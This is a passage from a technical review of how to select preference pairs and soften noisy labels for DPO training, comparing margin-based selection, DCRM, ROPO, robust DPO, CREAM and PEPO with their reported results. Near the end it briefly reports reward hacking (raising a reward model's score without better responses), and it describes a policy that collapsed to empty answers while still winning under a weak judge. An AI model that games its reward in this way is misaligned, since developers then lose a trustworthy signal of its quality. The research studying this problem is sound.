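Errors among the highest-scoring responses don't seem to be the main cause. If they were, choosing a response two standard deviations above the mean instead of the highest-scoring one should have helped consistently. With 400 responses, it raised the win rate by 1.6 points with the best rejected response but lowered it by 2.7 with the worst. This evidence is limited because AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge may share some of ArmoRM's preferences, such as one for bold text.

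### A cheaper version of the rule

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing the highest-scoring of all n responses and rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random ones. The lowest of five stands in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below, but judging by the table, this hardly matters. Under this rule, performance rose as n increased from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama between 100 and 200.

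The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. The instruction-tuned Llama reached 49.1% with 400 responses per prompt, compared with 45.2% in the same study's max–min run with five. But an earlier paper had reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five responses. Against that baseline, using 80 times as many responses would add less than 1 point.

Sampling many responses per prompt is also slow. At the speed Deng and colleagues reported for four GPUs, each round would take about 60 hours to generate 200 responses for each of 20,000 prompts, and another 80 hours to score them.

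### The case for small gaps

These results support choosing pairs with a fairly wide reward gap, and BeeS similarly keeps the pairs with the widest combined margins. Other researchers recommend the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, because the policy has the most to learn from pairs it can't yet rank.

An early example is *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), in which Yang, Cui and colleagues chose pairs before labelling them so that fewer human labels would be needed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy generated eight responses to each prompt, giving 28 possible pairs. For each prompt, they selected the two responses with the closest implicit rewards. PairRM, used in place of a human expert, then labelled the better one.

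Pairs with the smallest margins produced better policies than random pairs, and pairs with the largest margins produced worse ones. The same order held when the researchers took one random pair per prompt and ranked the pairs across the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the 15,000 with smaller ones lowered the win rate.

The policy ranked about 55% of the small-margin pairs the same way as PairRM, compared with 63% of the large-margin pairs, so PairRM's labels gave the policy more new information about the small-margin pairs.

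In each of three rounds, Yang and colleagues started with 10,000 prompts and labelled 5,000 pairs. The policy improved every round with small-margin pairs, but with random pairs it improved moderately for a round or two and then got worse. They also recommend labelling more pairs in early rounds than in late ones, though the evidence for this is thin. Win rates judged by GPT-4 were 13.5% with a shrinking labelling budget, 13.1% with a constant one and 12.1% with a growing one.

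PairRM both labelled the pairs and served as the main judge, although GPT-4 provided a second evaluation. The saving also matters less in ordinary iterative DPO, because a reward model can quickly score eight answers that a person would need a long time to rank.

### Small gaps in data that already has labels

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, applied a similar idea to fixed datasets. They ranked labelled pairs by the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and kept the lowest 10%. These include pairs with negative gaps, where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. The implicit rewards come from a separate model, the final Llama 3 policy from Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO recipe.

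They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on each selection. Before training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.6%. They also tested SDPO, an earlier method that they describe as favouring large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | SDPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
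| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

Choosing pairs with small score gaps beat random selection on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The benchmark's sampling error is between 2 and 3 points at these win rates, so no single difference is convincing, though the consistent direction is some evidence that small gaps help. More strikingly, a random tenth of the pairs came within 1.3 points of the full dataset or beat it.

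Qi and colleagues justify the rule with the DPO gradient, which gives a pair more weight when its implicit margin is small. That argument would apply to the margins of the policy being trained, but here the margins come from another model, and all pairs have equal weight when the policy starts training. The weight is also largest for negative margins, so the same argument would justify choosing mislabelled pairs first.

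Another of their experiments suggests that this is a real problem. They trained reward models on different shares of SHP and tested them on RewardBench. Training on the 10% of pairs with the lowest score gaps gave an accuracy of 70.6%, but training on the lowest 5% gave only 62.8%. A shortage of data probably did not cause the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and training on about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback gave 73.3%. The pairs with the very lowest gaps probably include many wrong labels.

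The rule for choosing pairs also affects what a reward model learns. On the Skywork dataset, a reward model trained on pairs with small gaps ranked 77.9% of hard chat pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for one trained on a random tenth of the data and 68.9% for one trained on all of it. On reasoning, it reached only 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the model trained on all the data. CRM, which keeps pairs with wide margins, showed the opposite pattern in one experiment.

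Longer responses explain some, but not most, of the benefit of small-gap selection. On the same dataset, taking the longest 10% of pairs raised overall accuracy from 71.9% to 73.0%, while small-gap selection raised it to 75.9%.

### Whether the two approaches conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once it is clear whose margin each rule uses and whether the label already exists.

| Study | Source of the margin | Source of the label | Timing of selection | Pairs that worked best |
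|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Skywork and a small DPO model | A dataset or a reward model | After labelling | Widest margins |
| Xiao and colleagues | ArmoRM | ArmoRM | The score sets the label | Wide gaps, but not the widest |
| Yang and colleagues | The current policy | PairRM | Before labelling | Smallest margins |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate DPO-trained model | A dataset | After labelling | Smallest margins, including negative ones |

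Whether a developer selects pairs before or after labelling matters because a wrong label changes the sign of the margin. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random and that the implicit margin of the better response over the worse one is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If the developer picks pairs with margins near zero and then gets them labelled, 10% of the labels are still wrong. If the developer instead labels the pairs first and keeps the 10% with the lowest margins, about 61% of the labels kept are wrong. Keeping the 10% with the highest margins leaves almost no wrong labels.

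The findings of Yang and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Deng and colleagues. A developer could ask for labels where the policy is unsure, then discard the pairs whose labels look doubtful. A pair can have both a small implicit margin and a large reward margin, which means it is new to the policy and probably labelled correctly.

Qi and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Deng and colleagues'. Both teams ranked labelled UltraFeedback pairs by implicit margin and kept about 10%, but from opposite ends of the ranking, and both beat random selection. One possible explanation is that Deng and colleagues' small model identifies typical, clearly labelled examples, while Qi and colleagues' stronger model is better at finding pairs that are hard but correct. Neither team tested the other's model as a selector.

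The evidence for wide margins is stronger on this dataset. Keeping the pairs with the widest implicit margins beat random selection by 7 points for both of Deng and colleagues' policies, compared with 0.9 points for keeping those with the smallest. Label noise is another reason to avoid the lowest margins in labelled data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the pairs with the lowest influence scores damaged their policies.

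### Large margins between similar responses

A wide reward margin can come with many differences that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to measure how much of the difference between two responses is useful. Their distance-calibrated reward margin divides a rescaled reward margin by the distance between the responses:

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

Here σ is the sigmoid, r is the reward margin, and e is the edit distance, which is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. p is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The rule scores every possible pair and keeps the one with the highest DCRM.

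In the bread example from the first section, max–min selection pairs B, the long answer with headings, with D, the wrong answer, for a reward margin of 2.5. C, the clear paragraph, beats D by 2.3. Suppose e + p is 400 for B and D but 150 for C and D. The first pair's DCRM is then 0.424/401, or 0.0011, and the second's is 0.409/151, or 0.0027. Selecting by DCRM therefore picks C and D, which keeps the factual correction and leaves out most of the difference in format.

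Across datasets built in different ways, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for reward margin alone. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the correlation for DCRM was only 0.20.

Huang and Goyal then used the rule instead of max–min selection to choose pairs from five of the policy's own responses. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, from 27.0% to 28.1% for Gemma-2B and from 22.36% to 22.41% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They suggest that the rule helped Llama 2 so little because the model's responses were already very similar.

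The rule helped more when the two responses came from different models, where differences in style are larger. For the small Llama, with one response from Gemma 2 and one from Mistral, the rule gave 24.5%, and choosing the pair with the widest reward margin from the same pool gave 21.7%.

The evidence supports the general idea better than the exact formula. In the Llama 2 data, the edit distance averaged 427 and the log-probability difference only 32, so the edit distance nearly determines the denominator. Yet removing it raised the length-controlled win rate to 24.0%, but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Removing the reward margin cut the win rate to 14.8%, so similarity alone is not a useful criterion.

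### Moderate margins and high scores

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at absolute scores as well as margins. Their annotator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, grades each response from 0 to 9. Their rule favours pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 and scores of at least 8, and it mixes the policy's own responses with responses from other models. They want both responses to be good, but two grades of at least 8 differ by at most 1, so with a margin of 2 or 3 only the chosen response can meet the threshold.

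The choices of margin, score threshold and source mix together raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average over six benchmarks by 2.5 points, so the effect of a moderate margin alone is unknown. Simpler grading instructions added 1.8 points and better prompts 1.1, for a total gain of 5.3 points with 14,000 pairs.

He and colleagues got the best results from prompts on which different models' responses received similar grades, whereas BeeS tends to keep prompts whose responses differ widely in score. The two measures aren't the same, since BeeS compares responses from a single policy, but a wide spread of scores is still not a reliable sign of a useful prompt.

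They also compared their Llama annotator with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Skywork scored higher on RewardBench (94.3 against 84.0), but the policy trained on the Llama annotator's labels did 1.4 points better on average. A reward model's benchmark accuracy was again a poor predictor of the quality of its preference pairs.

### Active selection against random pairs

Most of these gains are small, so it is important to compare them with random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares a two-stage active rule with random selection during online DPO.

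1. It ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, estimated as their average negative log-probability, and keeps the highest.
2. Among the responses to those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins.

A judge then labels the selected pairs. The alternative is to label randomly chosen pairs of responses. Both methods had the same labelling budget and used 625 training steps of 64 pairs each, with three random seeds per setting.

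Three small policies, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B, trained on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges included the older and weaker reward model DeBERTa, a strong Skywork model, the safety-focused Beaver-7B and GPT-5-mini. A larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on general instructions with three versions of GPT-5 as judges. The win rate compares each policy with its starting version, according to the judge that labelled its training pairs. The researchers also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check for any loss of general ability.

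These are the average results for harmlessness, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Beaver-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
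| Beaver-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Beaver-7B | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

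Active selection did not consistently raise win rates. Random pairs gave the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. With the three GPT-5 judges on general instructions, random pairs gave win rates between 53% and 58%, and active selection gave between 49% and 52%. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, with one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy taking 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

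### When the policy collapses

A weak judge's win rate can be misleading. With DeBERTa as the judge and random pairs, Qwen won 97.9% of comparisons with its starting version while its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The failure was more severe in a run with Gemma-2B and Beaver-7B, where the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. All 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the policy's win rate was still above 70%.

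Gemma-2B on harmlessness is also the clearest exception where active selection beat random selection. Random pairs lowered its accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver-7B and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while active selection barely lowered it. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern with DeBERTa.

These averages come from very few runs. Gemma's loss of 9.6 points with Beaver-7B has a standard deviation of 15.9 across three seeds, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing none. One collapse in three runs is weak evidence that random selection is less stable than active selection.

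The general-instruction runs cast further doubt on the exception. With Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen lost about 9 to 10 points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama lost 9.4 points under active selection and none under random selection. Large losses therefore also occurred under a strong judge, and active selection didn't reliably prevent them.

If active selection does sometimes protect a policy, the entropy stage may be why. The formula sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so it favours prompts that still get long answers. It would tend to skip prompts that the policy has begun to leave unanswered, which might slow a collapse into empty responses. This is a guess, because the experiments don't separate the two stages.

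### What the random baseline leaves untested

The results cover only policies with at most 7 billion parameters and one active rule, which picks the pairs with the largest implicit margins. Yang and colleagues had already found such pairs to be worse than random ones. The rule's failure therefore provides little evidence about small-margin selection.

The random baseline takes two responses at random and uses the judge to decide which is better, whereas max–min selection scores all the responses first. The baseline's pairs are therefore not a random subset of max–min pairs, and the experiments can't show whether max–min pairs would have done better.

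*Random Is Hard to Beat* also doesn't test filtering by agreement between reward models. Each run uses one judge and selects pairs before that judge labels anything, so the selection rule can't identify and remove pairs whose labels a second model would reverse.

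## Changing the loss instead of discarding pairs

A developer who doubts a label can keep the pair and soften the label, give the pair a smaller weight, or correct the loss for the expected share of wrong labels. These methods keep more prompts in the training set and make use of doubtful labels that are correct. In the earlier example of two reward models whose scores had a correlation of 0.5, discarding every pair that the checking model reversed would remove 135 correct labels along with 50 wrong ones.

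### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Write L(w, l) for the DPO loss when w is the chosen response and l the rejected one, and L(l, w) for the loss with the label reversed. Label smoothing, a standard technique in machine learning, trains on a mixture of the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · L(w, l) + ε · L(l, w)

With ε at 0.1, the policy trains as if w would win 90% of the time. The loss is lowest at an implicit margin of 2.2, so training doesn't push the margin beyond that. This limits overconfidence but doesn't correct wrong labels. On average, it has the same effect as reversing another 10% of the labels at random.

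Randomly flipped labels already weaken the preferences plain DPO learns. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people prefer one response with probability P and a fraction e of the labels are flipped, DPO learns a preference of P + (1 − 2P) · e. With 10% of labels flipped, a 75% preference becomes 70%, and smoothing pulls it even closer to 50%.

Robust DPO does the opposite. It subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it, with ε now standing for the flip rate:

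robust loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose that A is better than B in ten similar pairs and two of the ten labels are wrong, so ε is 0.2. The eight correct labels contribute 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 times L(A, B), and the two wrong ones subtract 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 times L(A, B). The L(B, A) terms cancel, since 2 × 0.8 equals 8 × 0.2. Dividing the remaining 6 L(A, B) by 0.6 gives 10 L(A, B), which is exactly the loss from ten correct labels.

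This works only on average, because the loss has no information about which two labels are wrong. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards the labelled preference for a single pair, omitting the constant β.

| Implicit margin | Plain DPO | Smoothed, ε = 0.2 | Robust, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
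| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

Smoothing reduces a pair's margin once the policy assigns the label a probability above 80%. The robust loss always favours a larger margin, so a policy that can memorise individual pairs will keep increasing their margins, including those of wrongly labelled pairs. Robust DPO therefore needs early stopping or some other limit. The correction also becomes less stable as the flip rate ε grows. At a flip rate of 40%, each pair's own loss is multiplied by three, and the result depends on large terms cancelling.

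### When the flip rate is wrong

A developer rarely knows the flip rate. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and random flips affect 10% of the labels, so 70% of the labels favour A. The table shows the preference a model would learn from each loss at different values of ε.

| Assumed ε | Smoothed loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 66% | 75% |
| 20% | 62% | 83% |
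| 30% | 58% | 100% |

The robust loss recovers the true preference only when ε is correct. If ε is too low, the learned preference is still weaker than the true one, but no worse than with plain DPO. If ε is too high, the policy becomes overconfident, and above 30% in this example, the loss has no minimum.

Reward model errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of pair, so an error rate that is correct on average can be wrong for those pairs. In an earlier example, 80 of 1,000 labels were wrong, and all 80 were among 100 pairs in which the shorter answer was better. In those 100 pairs, plain DPO learns to prefer the shorter answer only 20% of the time. With ε set to the correct average of 8%, the robust loss lowers this to 14%, while smoothing raises it to 25%. The robust loss strengthens whichever preference most labels support, so it makes the error worse where most labels are wrong.

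The disagreement rate between two reward models is a poor estimate of ε, even if the developer halves it on the assumption that each model causes half the disagreements. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, half the rate is 9.3%, close to the true ε of 8%. But when both models share a quirk, this estimate falls to 7% while the true ε rises to about 13%.

Checking a random sample by hand is more reliable. If people review 500 pairs and find 8% of the labels wrong, the sampling error is about ±2.4 percentage points. Disagreement can then help divide the pairs into groups with different values of ε. In the same example, the right values would be 27% for the pairs that the checking model reversed and about 4% for the rest.

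### Combining a noise-tolerant loss with filtering

Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, does not need a flip rate, though the developer still has to choose what share of the pairs to drop. It repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy with a loss that limits the influence of labels the policy strongly disputes.
2. Calculate the loss on every pair and leave out the chosen share with the highest losses.
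3. Sample new responses to make up for the prompts lost through filtering.

Plain DPO gives a pair more weight the more the policy disagrees with its label. In ROPO, the weight rises and then falls. Writing m for the labelled implicit margin, it is:

weight = 4α / (1 + α)² · σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m))

The setting α, which is at least 1, controls how cautious the loss is. With α at 10, a new pair has a weight of 0.99 at a margin of 0, 0.64 at −2 and 0.38 at −4. Plain DPO gives weights of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98 at the same margins.

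Liang and colleagues argue that the loss has to change before the filter can work, because plain DPO separates correct labels from wrong ones poorly until training has nearly finished. In their example, 30% of labels are flipped and people prefer the better response in each pair 60% of the time. The policy's predicted preferences must then be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a correctly labelled pair has a lower loss than a wrongly labelled one.

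The ROPO paper tests the method on three fixed datasets with 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Llama 2 models, and reports that flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by at most 4%. The method can handle random flips because the policy learns the majority preference, which gives the flipped pairs a high loss. If the labels came from a reward model that consistently overrates long answers, the policy would learn to prefer length. Pairs in which a short answer correctly won would then be among those with the highest losses, and the filter would remove them.

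### Penalising uncertain responses

An external estimate of uncertainty can identify doubtful pairs without relying on the policy's own loss. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used an ensemble of models to estimate the uncertainty of each response's reward. A simple version of its loss adds the chosen response's uncertainty to the implicit margin and subtracts the rejected response's. If the chosen response has an uncertainty of 1 and the rejected one 0, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If both have an uncertainty of 1, the uncertainties cancel and the pair keeps its full weight, even though it is more doubtful than the first pair.

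To prevent this, their main version multiplies each implicit reward by a factor that grows with its uncertainty. If the factor is 2 for both responses, the push starts at 1.0, twice that of plain DPO, and falls below plain DPO's only once the implicit margin passes 0.88. The factor therefore makes the policy learn faster from uncertain pairs at first, but later stops it from building up a wide margin on them. The method did better than plain DPO, both overall and on prompts whose responses had high uncertainty, in experiments on Anthropic's dialogues with GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Houliston and colleagues did not test it on the much larger models now in use.

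### An estimator that judges each pair

*Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds uncertainty estimates to iterative DPO. Besides the policy and a reward model, the method trains a classifier, called the estimator, that reads a prompt with two responses and predicts whether the preference label is right. In each round, the reward model ranks the policy's responses, and the estimator judges each candidate pair ten times with different parts of its network randomly switched off. Pairs on which the ten predictions agree are more likely to enter training. The loss also softens the labels of less certain pairs.

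This measure depends only on how much the predictions vary. By the printed formula, a pair counts as equally certain whether all ten runs give its label a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of being right. The formula would therefore keep near-ties and pairs whose labels the estimator consistently rejects.

After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model had a length-controlled win rate of 13.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.1% after ordinary DPO. Tests that remove parts of the method allow a rare comparison between selecting pairs and softening labels.

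| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 13.04% |
| Without softened labels | 12.70% |
| Without the extra term that raises the chosen response's probability | 12.39% |
| Without the estimator, training on all generated pairs | 10.84% |

Selection accounts for most of the gain, and the effect of softening is well within the benchmark's sampling error. However, the version without the estimator also trained on more pairs, so some of the difference could come from the amount of data. The softening result is also hard to interpret because the printed formula puts at least half the weight on the reversed label. That would teach the policy the wrong preference, so the experiments presumably used a different formula.

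### TUR-DPO and flipped labels

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from the reasoning in each response. A model breaks the response into short claims and draws a graph of which claims support which, and a verifier estimates whether each claim is correct. Uncertainty is high when three extractions of the graph differ or when the verifier is unsure. Each pair's weight is 1.2 / (1 + u), limited to between 0.05 and 1, where u is the average uncertainty of the two responses. The weight is 0.6 when u is 1 and 0.3 when u is 3.

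The loss also adds a score difference to the implicit margin, with each response scored on its accuracy and structure. To test the method against label noise, Abas and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and measured performance on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Labels flipped | DPO | TUR-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 62.8 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 56.2 | 60.9 | 4.7 |
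| 20% | 47.6 | 55.9 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 42.1 | 51.3 | 9.2 |

TUR-DPO kept 82% of its original score at the highest noise level, compared with 72% for DPO. Weighting alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A pair gets the same weight whichever response is labelled as preferred, so weighting can't single out flipped labels. Without flips, weighting alone scored 58.9, almost the same as DPO. The researchers did not test weighting alone with flipped labels.

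The score difference doesn't explain the result either, at least in the formula as printed. Suppose it adds 1 to the margin when the better response is chosen and subtracts 1 when the label is flipped. At the start of training, the gradient weight is then 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the flipped one, so the wrong label has more influence. The measured improvement may be real, but its cause is unclear.

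Abas and colleagues also warn against calculating the weights from the model being trained, because a policy that gives more weight to pairs it already ranks confidently can reinforce its own mistakes. They recommend using a frozen or delayed copy of the model instead.

### How CREAM softens its labels

CREAM (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) relies on such an earlier copy. It is designed for self-rewarding training, which has no separate reward model. Each round goes as follows.

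1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The current policy and the previous round's policy both rank the five by implicit reward, measured against the initial model.
3. For each prompt, Kendall's tau measures how well the rankings agree. It is the share of the ten possible pairs that both models order the same way, minus the share they order differently.
4. Rescaling tau to run from 0 to 1 and averaging over all prompts gives a consistency rate, C.
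5. The current policy's highest- and lowest-ranked responses become the training pair, and DPO trains with the loss C · L(w, l) + (1 − C) · L(l, w).

This is label smoothing with ε = 1 − C. The first round has no earlier implicit reward, so it ranks responses by their probability under the initial model.

The two earlier rankings of the bread answers (B, C, A, E, D and C, A, B, D, E) agree on seven of ten pairs, so tau is 0.4, which rescales to 0.7. If 0.7 were also the average over all prompts, every pair in the round would have a 70:30 label, and the target implicit margin would be 0.85.

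CREAM is meant to keep the policy from learning a strong preference between two equally good responses, but a single value of C can't separate such pairs from clear ones. The label on B and D, which both models rank the same way, is softened as much as the label on a pair they rank differently. C also counts disagreements about middle-ranked responses that are never used in training, so it probably understates agreement on the max–min pairs.

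### CREAM's results

Wang, He and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for two rounds. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.2% | – | 49.4% | – |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
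| CREAM with a fixed C | 80.9% | 81.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External reward model with answer labels | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

On Llama 2, CREAM's main benefit was preventing the collapse that ordinary self-rewarding caused in the second round. A fixed amount of softening did nearly as well, so measuring agreement added little there, though it added about 2 points on Llama 3. Better labels mattered far more for Llama 2, where the external reward model led by about 9 points.

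CREAM also made successive models agree more. The consistency rate between the new model and the previous one was 0.73 after the first round and 0.92 after the second, compared with 0.39 and 0.46 for ordinary self-rewarding. Exact-pair agreement, which would be 5% by chance, rose from 19% to 59% under CREAM and from 3% to 12% under ordinary self-rewarding.

### Why agreement with an earlier version is weak evidence

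The previous policy is a poor independent check on the current policy, which started from its weights and inherited its mistakes. Suppose two models each rank 30% of pairs wrongly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the agreed rankings are right. If they are closely related and both wrong on the same 25% of pairs, they agree on 90%, but only 72% of the agreed rankings are right.

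Softened labels also change the policy less in each round, which by itself makes successive rankings more alike. If the policy didn't change, the consistency rate would be 1 and CREAM would stop softening its labels. At a rate of 0.92, it would soften them by only 8% in the next round. Yet Wang, He and colleagues found that at least 30% of rankings were wrong, both on RewardBench and on self-labelled pairs with known answers. SCIR, described earlier, has a similar problem because it trains its two judges to agree.

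To test an independent comparison, the researchers calculated C with the external reward model instead of the previous model. After one round, Llama 2's average accuracy was 50.2%, up from 48.8% with the previous model, while Llama 3's hardly changed, at 81.6% compared with 81.7%. The policy still chose the pairs, so the reward model affected only how much the labels were softened. An independent model can give a better estimate of the error rate, but using that estimate only to set a single softening value makes little use of it.

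### Trusting the lowest estimate

Pessimistic methods handle uncertainty by favouring responses that several models all rate well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, PEPO, which divides the preference pairs into equal, non-overlapping subsets and trains one policy on each. It uses a version of DPO that learns slightly smaller margins, and saves memory by training small add-on weights instead of full copies of the model. PEPO then combines the policies to write a response, taking the lowest probability that any of them gives.

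| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Policy 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lowest, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Averaging favours A, which two policies like and one does not. Taking the lowest estimate favours B, which all three find fairly likely. (The full method also adjusts each policy's probabilities by an amount that depends on the prompt.)

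In tests on UltraFeedback, the win rate of ordinary DPO rose for the first few passes over the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Two policies were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Using more made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each policy then learned from fewer pairs. At its best point, the Llama version of PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with its starting model, compared with 70.7% for the better of two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%.

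Splitting the data helps with errors that differ between subsets, such as randomly flipped labels. Like CRM, it can't remove a bias that affects all the labels, such as a reward model's tendency to score responses with headings higher.

PEPO is also awkward to use in iterative DPO because it produces a rule for combining several policies instead of a single model to train further, so Barla and colleagues recommend it for the last stage of training. A developer could train one model to imitate the ensemble after each round, but this would take more computation and might lose some of the ensemble's caution.

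*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that conservative offline training can worsen reward hacking in later stages of training. Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the responses. This may be because a policy kept close to its original data learns little about the unusual responses it will produce once later training moves it away. PEPO's results don't contradict this finding, because those tests ended with the offline stage, and a policy that looks safer after one round might still do worse in later rounds.

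### Costs and assumptions compared with filtering

These methods differ in what they need to know about the errors, and most of them cost more than plain DPO.

| Method | Main assumption | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | One amount of softening suits every pair | Almost none |
| Robust DPO | Flips are random and their rate is known | Almost none |
| ROPO | Wrong labels cause the highest losses | Repeated filtering and new responses |
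| Uncertainty-Penalized DPO | Ensemble disagreement identifies doubtful rewards | An ensemble to score each response |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues' framework | Unstable predictions identify doubtful labels | An estimator, run ten times per pair |
| TUR-DPO | Unstable or doubtful reasoning makes a pair less reliable | Claim graphs and checks for each response |
| CREAM | Agreement with the previous policy indicates accuracy | Scoring each response with an earlier model |
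| PEPO | Policies trained on different subsets make different errors | Several policies for each response |

Filtering also requires assumptions, since a developer has to choose which scores to trust and how many pairs to keep. But it shortens DPO training, which softening or reweighting every pair does not.

Softening a pair's label to 50:50 still affects training, unlike discarding the pair, because it pulls the implicit margin back towards zero whenever the policy starts to prefer either response. If two answers are equally good and differ only in their headings, this teaches the policy that headings don't matter. If one answer is clearly better and only the label is in doubt, the 50:50 label teaches a false tie, and discarding the pair would do less harm.
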